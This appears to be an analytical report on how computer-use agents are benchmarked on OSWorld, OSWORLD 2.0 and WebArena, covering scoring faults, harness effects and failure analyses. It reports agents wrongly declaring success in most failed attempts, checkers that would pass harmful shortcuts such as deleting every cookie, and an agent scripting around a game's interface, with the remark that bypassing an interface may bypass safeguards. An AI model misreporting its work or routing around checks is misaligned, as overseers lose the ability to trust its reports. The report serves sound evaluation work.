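If coding agents can already do much of this work, their rapid progress might be a good guide to what computer-use agents will soon be able to do. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that an agent's success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the task takes a person. A model's ability can therefore be described as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time.

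*OSWORLD 2.0* also checked whether the time a person needs for a task predicts how hard it is for agents, and found that it does only in part. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. But of the tasks that take less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. A person can easily close the drifting pop-up in the hotel-booking task, for example.

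The 11.1% that were easy for agents amount to only one, two or three tasks. About 70% of the benchmark's tasks take a person more than an hour, so few take less than half an hour. The published percentages for that shorter group are possible only if it contains 9, 18 or 27 tasks.

A task also counted as "easy" only if the average partial score across five models, apparently including weak ones such as Qwen 3.7-Plus, was above 0.7. A task that the best model handled well could therefore still count as hard. The result is good evidence that agents can fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, but a poor estimate of how often the best agents fail them.

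Other results suggest that much of the progress in coding carries over. With the same ready-made commands, GPT-5.5 completed 48.2% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, compared with 24.3% for GPT-5.4. On WeaveBench, pass rates in OpenAI's GPT-5 series rose from 1.8% for GPT-5.1-codex to 33.3% for GPT-5.5. However, successive models improve at many things at once, so better coding may not account for all of the gains.

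Progress in computer use will probably track progress in coding most closely on tasks that an agent can complete through files or commands. A time horizon measured on software tasks is much less informative about work that depends on timing, fine visual judgement, or a program that can only be operated through its screen.

### Will code replace most clicking?

One argument for code is speed, since text-based agents needed less than half the time or number of exchanges that screen agents did in the experiments above. Screen agents are no longer clearly more accurate either, even on OSWorld, which researchers built to test screen control. Code is harder to use with software that lacks good commands, but a coding model can write them itself. GPT-5.5 made the repairs that let Zhou and colleagues' command-line agent score higher than the best screen agent. It could tell from the checkers which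 operations mattered, but a software company that wanted agents to use its product would know that too.

The first argument for visual control is that some information exists only on the screen. Li and colleagues list several examples. An emoji may display incorrectly even when the file stores it correctly. Matching two colours or lining up parts of a drawing means adjusting one in response to how the result looks. Some websites check how the pointer moves and reject movements that look artificial. Lu and colleagues' puzzles include controls whose behaviour an agent can discover only by moving something and watching what happens.

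Some of the evidence for screen control is weaker than it appears. In OSWorld-MCP, none of the supplied text tools could do 79 of the 309 tasks, and Fan and colleagues give recolouring slides as an example. This doesn't show that a suitable tool couldn't be made. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 write its own code, it completed 89.4% of OSWorld's presentation tasks without seeing a slide, compared with 82.6% through screen control.

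A model can sometimes play even a fast-moving game by writing code. In OSWORLD 2.0, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the model could react to a changing screen. This approach requires running code inside the page, which a locked-down company system or a remote desktop may not allow, and an agent that bypasses an interface may also bypass its safeguards.

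Code will probably replace much of the clicking in software that stores its work in accessible files or offers good commands. The need to look at the screen should decline more slowly, because an agent that edits a file still has to check how the edit changed the document a person will open. For the purchase orders, the agent could run a script on a copy of the workbook, then open the copy in the spreadsheet program to check the baseline row, totals and layout before replacing the original.

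## How short computer tasks are scored and what the scores show

A benchmark has to check an agent's work automatically, by a rule fixed in advance. OSWorld, the best-known test of desktop computer use, does this with a program that inspects the computer after each attempt.

### One task from start to finish

In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues give the settings for a task much like the expense form. The agent's instruction is to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions, using the files in a folder.

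Before the agent begins, the benchmark downloads a workbook and pictures of receipts to the desktop of an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine. It then opens the workbook in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, so the agent starts with a user's work already in progress.

Every attempt starts with the same arrangement of windows. In 2024, researchers tested the effect of changing it, using 28 tasks on which one of their agents did well, with a success rate of 50.79%. When they moved or shrank the windows or cluttered the screen with other programs, the rate fell to between 15% and 37%.

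In the original experiments, the agent had at most 15 steps and could stop earlier by declaring the task done or impossible. The benchmark's software then brought the spreadsheet window to the front, copied the workbook out of the virtual machine and compared certain cells with those in a correct copy prepared beforehand. The checker returned 1 for success, 0 for failure and, on some tasks, a fraction for partial success, regardless of the steps the agent took.

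The benchmark has 134 checking functions for its 369 tasks because different tasks need different checks. If the task is to remove Amazon's cookies, the checker reads the browser's cookie data. If the task is to add addresses to an email, the checker looks for them in the mail program's accessibility tree.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because the instruction asks for a feature that the program lacks. The agent earns full marks on these by saying that the task can't be done. An agent that gave this answer for every task would score 8.1%. None of the screenshot-only agents in the original experiments scored that high.

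### What the 2025 repair changed

OSWorld's developers, the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Users still found about 300 problems. A team of about ten spent roughly two months fixing them, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

Many of the faults came from live websites. Some sites had started blocking automated visitors, and others had changed their layout, so some checkers could no longer find the HTML they searched for. The team changed some checkers to use the page's URL instead and moved certain tasks to similar sites that were easier to reach.

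Other faults were in the starting state. One task asks the agent to paste a picture at the cursor, which the setup program moves to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the document had not finished loading, the keypresses had no effect and the task began with the cursor in the wrong place. The repaired version waits for the document to open.

The team also found checkers that rejected good work. In one task, a user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change the spacing of the empty line or leave it alone. In another case, the developers had labelled changing the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible, but agents found an extension that did it.

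XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checkers and kept the tasks unchanged where it could, so that old and new scores would be comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark task by task, says the update also altered most of the instructions, and found that the developers had changed another 10% of them since then. Either way, some of the rise in scores after July 2025 may come from easier or clearer tasks, and two results labelled "OSWorld-Verified" may not come from identical tests.

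### How browser tests differ

WebArena avoids the problems of using live websites by running its own, including a shop, a forum and a copy of the software-hosting service GitLab. Its 812 tasks often require an answer as well as a change to a site, so its checkers compare text, web addresses and page contents.

Comparing text answers is difficult because the same fare can be written as "£18" or "18.00 pounds." WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, converts each answer to a standard form for its type before comparing it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified when it could use both screenshots and the page's DOM.

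Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites, which makes it more realistic but harder to score. Evaluators normally can't check a company's database to confirm that a booking or settings change went through, so a person or a model has to judge success from the record of the attempt. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of its Atlas browser, but doesn't describe in its announcement how the attempts were judged.

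The tasks, the inputs and the ways of deciding success all differ, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 handles live websites better than WebArena's copies.

### From 12% to 90%

The best overall score when OSWorld launched was 12.24%, which is usually cited as the starting point for progress on the benchmark. GPT-4 achieved it by reading accessibility trees, without seeing the screen. The best agent that used only screenshots scored 5.80%, which is the fairer starting point for computer use in the strict sense.

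The results from 2025 onwards come from OSWorld-Verified. All except GPT-5.4's appear in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results last updated on 7 August 2026.

| Date | System | What it worked with | Step limit | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Accessibility tree only | 15 | 12.2 |
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | Screenshots | 15 | 5.8 |
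| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots | 50 | 43.9 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Screenshots | 100 | 62.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Screenshots | Not stated | 75.0 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Screenshots and code | 100 | 90.2 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Screenshots | 100 | 86.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% in August 2026 under the same conditions as Claude Fable 5. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent is a harness built around one or more models and has a separate channel for running code.

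Repairs to the benchmark and higher step limits explain part of this rise, but not most of it. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 42.1 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 had a year earlier. Extra steps don't explain that gap either, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50.

### Who the humans were

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it described the model's 75.0% score as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The human figure comes from the original 2024 paper, in which Xie and colleagues asked university computer science students to attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks correctly (72.36%), with a median time of 112 seconds per task. A significant number took 15 minutes or more.

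The students are a reasonable stand-in for a capable person using an unfamiliar program, but a poor one for an accountant who uses a spreadsheet every day. Under the same conditions, they completed about 88% of 100 WebArena tasks correctly.

The students also took the test before it was repaired, so faults in the benchmark may have caused some of their failures. A new group might well do better on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab was still using the students' 2024 score when it released that version, so OpenAI compared a model's score on the repaired tasks with a human score on the original ones.

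Even without these problems, the difference would be too small to settle anything. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* tasks is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 75% on 361 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 361), or about 4.5 percentage points, so GPT-5.4's result is consistent with a long-run success rate between about 70.5% and 79.5%. The human figure has a similar margin.

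The students and the model attempted largely the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is more sensitive than a comparison of their averages. Even then, a lead of only nine or ten tasks would be statistically clear only if their outcomes differed on about 23 tasks or fewer. They would have had to fail nearly all the same tasks, which seems unlikely.

Claude Fable 5 scored 13.6 points higher than the students, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. It scored 2.6 points higher than Claude Opus 5, which is as inconclusive as GPT-5.4's lead of the same size over the students.

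### Why two scores may not be comparable

Changing only the step limit can alter how the models rank. The table gives OSWorld-Verified scores from Yutori for models that XLANG Lab's team tested at three step limits.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
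| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is four points ahead of OpenCUA-72B with a limit of 15 steps and 18 points ahead with a limit of 100. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions if nothing goes wrong, so Claude presumably used many of the extra steps to look around and recover from mistakes. The three models that stopped improving after 50 steps may have been repeating the same actions by then.

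The harness matters about as much. Four systems built around Claude Opus 4.5, each allowed 100 steps, scored 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside a commercial harness that could also run code. Agent S3 raised its score with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9% by making ten attempts at each task and picking one to submit. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but it costs roughly ten times as much and may not be possible when an attempt does something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

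Screenshot resolution can change a score by a similar amount, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, can have a similar effect. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 at the highest effort, "xhigh", in a research environment that it says can behave slightly differently from its products.

The number of tasks varies too. Eight of the 369 require Google Drive and often fail to load, so developers may leave them out, according to the benchmark's official site, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. A system that completed 271 of the other 361 would score 75.1%. On the full set it would score between 73.4% and 75.6%, depending on how many of those eight it completed.

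Newer versions of OSWorld with similar names add to the confusion. NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, scored 53.8% on OSWorld 2.1 at low reasoning effort. That score doesn't show that Terra is worse than GPT-5.4, because OSWorld 2.1 is a different test from OSWorld-Verified and its scores have no direct equivalent there.

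Developers measure many scores themselves. XLANG Lab normally verifies a result by running the agent's code under common settings, though institutions it trusts can submit their records instead. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's 75.0% itself, and the score does not appear among the verified results. Steel.dev ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first on its leaderboard and notes that the score comes from Alibaba.

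Websites that collect scores can be misleading. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, although OpenAI reported 47.3%. A model can score 8% by calling every task impossible, so a score of 8.6% suggests that the harness didn't work with the model, but the cause is unclear.

Verified results are the best basis for comparison if the step limit and type of system also match. Most come from single runs, however, so they give little idea of how much a score would change if the test were repeated.

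### What the tasks require

Epoch AI classified all 361 OSWorld tasks to find out what a high score would mean. One reviewer went through every task and a second checked a random sample. Both found the tasks realistic but mostly simple, such as adding page numbers to a document or saving a spreadsheet in another format. The median task needs six actions. About 12% need more than 20 and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

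An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. For example, a single command installs an extension in VS Code. In another 30%, code can replace much of the clicking. In one of these, the agent must fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it. It has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

An agent whose harness has no tool for running code can still run code by opening a terminal on the screen and typing into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling data this way. The scores in the "screenshots" rows of the table may therefore reflect a good deal of programming.

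The 45% estimate may be too low for current models, since GPT-5.5 completed most OSWorld tasks using only code in Li and colleagues' experiment. A higher OSWorld score could therefore come from better coding, with no change in how well the model uses a mouse.

Interpreting the instruction can be harder than carrying it out. In one task, the agent must align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on some of the slides the box belongs to a group. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to be fair.

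People completed 72% of tasks, so Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity can affect no more than 28%. That limit applies only to tasks that people failed because of ambiguity. People may have guessed correctly on many other ambiguous tasks, and a model could guess differently.

About 10% of the tasks rely on live information from the internet, and about 10% contain serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. These errors make scores around 90% hard to interpret. A perfect agent would be marked wrong on some of the faulty tasks. An agent that passed nearly all of them would either have guessed what a faulty checker would accept or have been tested after tasks were repaired.

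### An audit of recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attempt recorded as a failure had been scored incorrectly. They sampled 150 public records of such attempts from five benchmarks, covering different agents and kinds of task. Each record contained the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed every record without access to each other's answers. They classified each record as a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task or an unclear case, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the records, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the classification or the cause. If the two groups agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. For the remaining 46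 records, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The checker had rejected acceptable work in 16 cases (10.7%), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7%).

| Benchmark | What its checker inspects | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
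| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business application | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, for questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One of the broken OSWorld tasks asked for the computer's battery percentage. Linux lists batteries in a system folder, and that folder was empty on the virtual machine, so no agent could have found the percentage.

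The AssistantBench tasks broke for a different reason. In one, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, tried Google instead and met a CAPTCHA. The five WebArena errors all came from comparing text too strictly.

The absence of scoring errors in WorkArena's 24 attempts suggests that structured business records are easier to check than free text, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

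The overall rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% that accounts only for sampling error. The reviewers also often disagreed. On the 104 records that people examined, which include the hardest cases, the share of verdicts marked wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The audit is good evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common enough to matter, but its figures for single benchmarks are rough.

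It also breaks down the 122 genuine failures by cause. Not checking results or not responding to them caused 39.3%, and bad planning caused 35.2%. Only 13.9% came from carrying out an action badly, such as clicking the wrong control. In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

### Attempts that pass when they should fail

Using the audit to correct OSWorld scores upwards requires assuming that checkers wrongly rejected the same share of a system's recorded failures as in the OSWorld sample (8 out of 57). A system that scores 75% on 361 tasks has about 90 recorded failures. Under that assumption, about 13 of them were really successes, and the true score would be 78.5%.

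The correction works only if every recorded success is genuine. Dong and colleagues couldn't test this because their audit examined only attempts that the benchmarks had marked as failures. If about 5% of the 271 recorded successes were wrong, they would cancel out the wrongly recorded failures. The researchers say that a sample of the recorded successes still needs to be reviewed.

A checker can pass an agent that did the task wrong. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom, and the user asks to zoom out a little because the cells are too big to click. Epoch AI found that the checker tests only whether the zoom has decreased, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

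The cookie task may have a similar weakness. In the simplified version that Xie and colleagues print, the checker looks only for Amazon's cookies. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass that check, even though it would also sign the user out of most other websites.

Scoring faults that wrongly pass an agent are harder to discover than those that wrongly fail one. Developers have good reason to complain when their agent fails a task it seems to have completed, and those complaints led to many of the 2025 repairs, but few people investigate a pass. The known examples may therefore understate the problem, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

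### Using a model as the judge

A model used as a judge can accept answers that a fixed script would reject, and it can assess the whole attempt as well as the end result. But it can also be wrong, as when ByteDance's judge for training UI-TARS-2 passed a relatively high share of failed attempts.

A judge's agreement with people depends heavily on the evidence it receives. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which a judge that could investigate the work agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a model that only answered a prompt.

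In the audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the records. This overstates their reliability because most of the records were genuine failures, so two judges who usually answered "failure" would often agree by chance. On the 104 records that people reviewed, each model agreed with each human group 76% to 82% of the time, while the two human groups agreed with each other 85.6% of the time.

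When the judges saw only the text, without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of checker errors found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet. A judge that reads only an agent's account of its work will miss many of the checker's errors.

Other researchers use model judges to score the stages of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a separate project, divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks its judges against 67,000 human annotations. For the taxi claim, the subgoals might be opening the form, entering the amount, choosing the category and submitting. Scoring each subgoal shows where an attempt went wrong, so a developer can tell a typing error from a misplaced click.

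Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method and 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld. An agent can reach the right result without completing every expected subgoal, so the 7.7-point gap does not measure false passes.

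## What happens on tasks that take people hours

The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's successor, *OSWORLD 2.0*, has 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks. The 20.6% was the best result in the new benchmark's first published tests, in June 2026.

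### A travel claim in 493 steps

Task 008 in *OSWORLD 2.0* is a more realistic expense claim than the £18 taxi claim, which involved one fare and one form. An employee who attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford wants to claim back the cost of registration, flights and accommodation. According to the instruction, the receipts should be in the inbox, the charges in the bank account and the employee's personal details in an earlier claim. A guide to the company's rules is already open.

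At step 9 of one attempt the researchers describe, the agent reaches the part of the guide that gives an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It can't guess these codes, and it won't start the claim form for another 280 steps.

Next the agent goes through the inbox. A receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for the service fee and $247.38 for taxes, and it has to pick out the total of $2,353.99. At step 139 it opens the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank account to show travel charges and compares them with the receipts. It then runs a short program to assemble three Word documents of evidence, fills in the form, and submits the claim at step 492.

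The finished expense claim earned 0.76 out of 1. It looked complete, with five lines, three attachments and an approver, but the location for the daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments.

While the agent is working, a new email can arrive and change one of the figures. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve.

### How the tasks work

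XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In the original OSWorld, tasks broke when websites blocked visitors or changed their layouts. Running copies avoids this and lets the checker read each site's final records. The copies have invented names, partly to keep an agent that closes a tab from looking for the real Gmail. About 65% of the tasks need at least two applications or websites.

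In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive during the attempt and change what the agent should do. In six, something is missing or contradictory and the agent should ask the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts prepared for the task. Agents in the original OSWorld were told not to ask questions.

After each attempt, the checker compares the computer's final state with a list of scoring points, averaging 27.25 per task. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, one of the project's leaders, said the points carry different weights. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while handling the fact the whole task depends on earns much more. Ordinary code checks most of the points, and a model judge decides 11.53% of the total score.

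The partial score is the share of this credit that an agent earns, averaged over all tasks. Binary completion, which Epoch AI charts, counts only tasks where every point passes. The travel claim counts as 0.76 of a task in the partial score and as zero in binary completion.

Binary completion is a harsh measure on tasks with so many points, because an agent must satisfy every one. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 points, it would complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of its tasks. Similarly, if the checker had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work on each point, it would fail about 24% of perfect attempts.

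To guard against this, XLANG Lab had two people complete every task and looked for gaps in the scoring by studying leading agents' attempts. Some problems remained. GPT-5.5 labelled the records of earlier attempts, and people verified its labels. A scoring or environment problem, such as an expired session or an unavailable file, had plausibly played a part in about 40% of the attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most attempts had other faults too, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the scores are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat 100% as the practical maximum.

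The choice of tasks also limits how well the scores measure ordinary work. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation, and only a few came from interviews with practitioners. Yuan said the team discarded tasks based on video tutorials if an agent could do them without watching the video or solve them with a script. Because the tasks were chosen partly for their difficulty, a score of 20.6% doesn't measure the share of office work the model can do.

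### The results from June 2026

XLANG Lab itself ran the tests in the table, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The last three columns are averages per task.

| Model | Actions | Binary (%) | Partial (%) | Steps | Actions taken | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 103 | 482 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 161 | 597 | 150,000 |
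| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 95 | 150 | 37,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5 | 49.3 | 191 | 191 | 259,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 | 318 | 150,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | 253 | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | 327 | 70,800 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Single | 4.6 | 22.1 | 179 | 179 | 63,000 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8 | 21.5 | 174 | 174 | 28,900 |

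With only 108 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 20.6% score runs from 13.0% to 28.2%. Opus 4.8 completed only about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5, so another set of similar tasks could plausibly reverse their order. GPT-5.5 used about a sixth as many output tokens as Opus 4.8, and it scored about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

The two scores together show where the leading models differed. Opus 4.8 earned full credit on 20.6% of tasks, so its average on the rest was:

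(54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) = 0.43

The same calculation gives 0.42 for GPT-5.5. The two models got about equally far on the tasks they failed to complete. Nearly all of the difference in their partial scores comes from the extra tasks that Opus 4.8 finished.

Batching roughly halved the number of steps for both Opus models. It also led them to take more actions, about two and a half times as many for Opus 4.8, perhaps because an extra action no longer requires an extra round. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. Binary completion rose by 2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.3 points for Opus 4.7, a difference of only two to five tasks. The partial score rose by 5.5 points for Opus 4.8 and hardly changed for Opus 4.7. These totals don't support the concern that a missed click would spoil the rest of a batch.

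### Completion falls as tasks get longer

XLANG Lab also divided the tasks by the time that a person would need. The table gives binary completion for four models, as percentages.

| Model | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | Over 163 min (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
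| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Completion rates fall gradually for tasks that take people up to a little over two hours, then drop sharply. The zeros in the last column are based on only 17 tasks, so the true rates could be higher. A model that could complete 16% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in twenty. The task times are also rough, because two annotators each chose a range, such as two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints.

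The breakdown leaves out Opus 4.8, which was already the best model in June, so it can't show whether newer models also fail on every task that takes a person nearly three hours.

### Scores since June

By September, the best published binary score had more than doubled. Part of that improvement is possible without a new model. *StateAct* (2026) describes a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 that has the agent check a program's internal state before relying on the screen and passes some of the work to helper agents.

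| System | Binary (%) | Partial (%) | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | XLANG Lab's own test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in *StateAct* | 26.9 | 61.6 | The harness's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33 | 77.67 | A copy of the public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Above 45 | Above 60 | Apparently Anthropic's test, cited with Yuan's talk |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6, on an offline set | OpenAI's own test |

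With the same model, the *StateAct* harness completed about seven more tasks than XLANG Lab's harness, at roughly a ninth of the cost. The difference in tasks completed is within the margin of error, and the developers were testing their own work, but a gain would be consistent with the large effects that harnesses have on OSWorld-Verified.

The improvement to 44.33% is too large for sampling error to explain. Opus 5 completed about 48 tasks, and even with a margin of error of 9.4 points, its range is well above Opus 4.8's. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned about 60% of the credit, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. The leaderboard entry alone doesn't show who ran the test.

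Anthropic noted that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on certain tasks because safeguards intervened, so their scores reflect the safeguards as well as what the models can do. The figures for Fable 5.1 are therefore only lower bounds on its ability, and they don't show whether it beats Opus 5.

OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it can't be compared with 44.33%. It is only loosely comparable with Opus 5's partial score of 77.67%, because OpenAI used an offline set of tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra's score on OSWorld 2.1 doesn't belong in the table either, because XLANG Lab changes tasks, websites and checkers between releases and says that results are comparable only within one release. The lab's June results come from the 24 June release.

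### How long attempts go wrong

XLANG Lab analyzed failures by the June models, mainly GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The labels described above can overlap and show only roughly how common each problem was. Stopping too early or wrongly declaring success appeared in 83% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 80% of Opus 4.7's. Misreading the screen or failing to locate something on it appeared in 20% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 46% of Opus 4.7's. XLANG Lab concludes that basic screen control was not the main problem. This conclusion fits GPT-5.5, which did most of its work through code, better than it fits Opus 4.7.

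Some attempts failed because the agent lost a detail it had already read. In the travel claim, Opus 4.7 transferred most of the evidence to the form but had lost the exact daily allowance and attachment requirements by the time it submitted it. In other attempts, agents lost a file format or naming rule from the original instruction. Yuan gave the example of a number that an agent reads near the start and no longer has at step 300. Such losses also help explain why agents sometimes handle the hardest part of a task and then get a simple field wrong.

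Newer models still have this problem to some extent. In Shen and colleagues' November 2026 tests, losing copied information between applications was among the most frequent errors. Their harness may have contributed, because it gave each agent only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps.

Agents also missed information that arrived after they had made a plan. In the purchase-order task, the manager reverses her decision on a camera for the marketing team while the agent is reading staff requests. Later she raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Each message can make a line incorrect after the agent has filled it in. MiniMax M3 noticed some of the corrections, but both it and Opus 4.7 missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase.

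The case illustrates how an agent can miss an update, but the scores don't show that updates make tasks harder to complete. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks in which messages arrive midway, a higher rate than they achieved overall, though ten tasks are too few to conclude much. The detailed cases of missed updates all come from the June models or older ones.

The evidence that agents guess instead of asking also comes only from these older models, and the best of them sometimes did ask. In one task, a student wants help applying for a DS-2019, a document needed for a US exchange visa. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before the signature and asked for a new certificate.

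In the attempt the researchers describe step by step, the agent then examined the replacement file. It was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the original, so the agent asked about that too. The replacement was presumably a by-product of how the benchmark supplies files, but a careful assistant would have asked the same question. Only six tasks test this kind of judgement. Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the credit on them and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, though each completed only one.

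Skipped verification is easiest to see in a video-editing task. The user is afraid of spiders and wants every spider in a 19-second video game clip covered in black. Opus 4.7 extracted sample frames, estimated where the spiders were, and wrote a script that drew 14 black boxes at set times. The output had the right length and number of frames, but about eight and a half seconds in, the box was on the right while the spider was on the left.

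The researchers attribute this mainly to poor visual precision, but anyone who watched the clip once would have noticed the spider. In all the models studied, recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of activity.

Poor checking also appears in the tests of newer models, unlike missed updates and guessing. In a simulated bank, Shen and colleagues saw an agent submit the same transfer twice. On a travel site, an agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. In both cases the screen showed plausible progress, but the underlying records were wrong.

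Other failures had little to do with losing track. One task asks the agent to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a design program. In the published attempt, the agent worked in FreeCAD and a terminal for 202 steps and produced a convincing bracket, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the attempt scored 0.35. A better memory would not help much if the agent misreads the drawing, nor would it help with the drifting pop-up on the hotel site.

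### What other long-task benchmarks add

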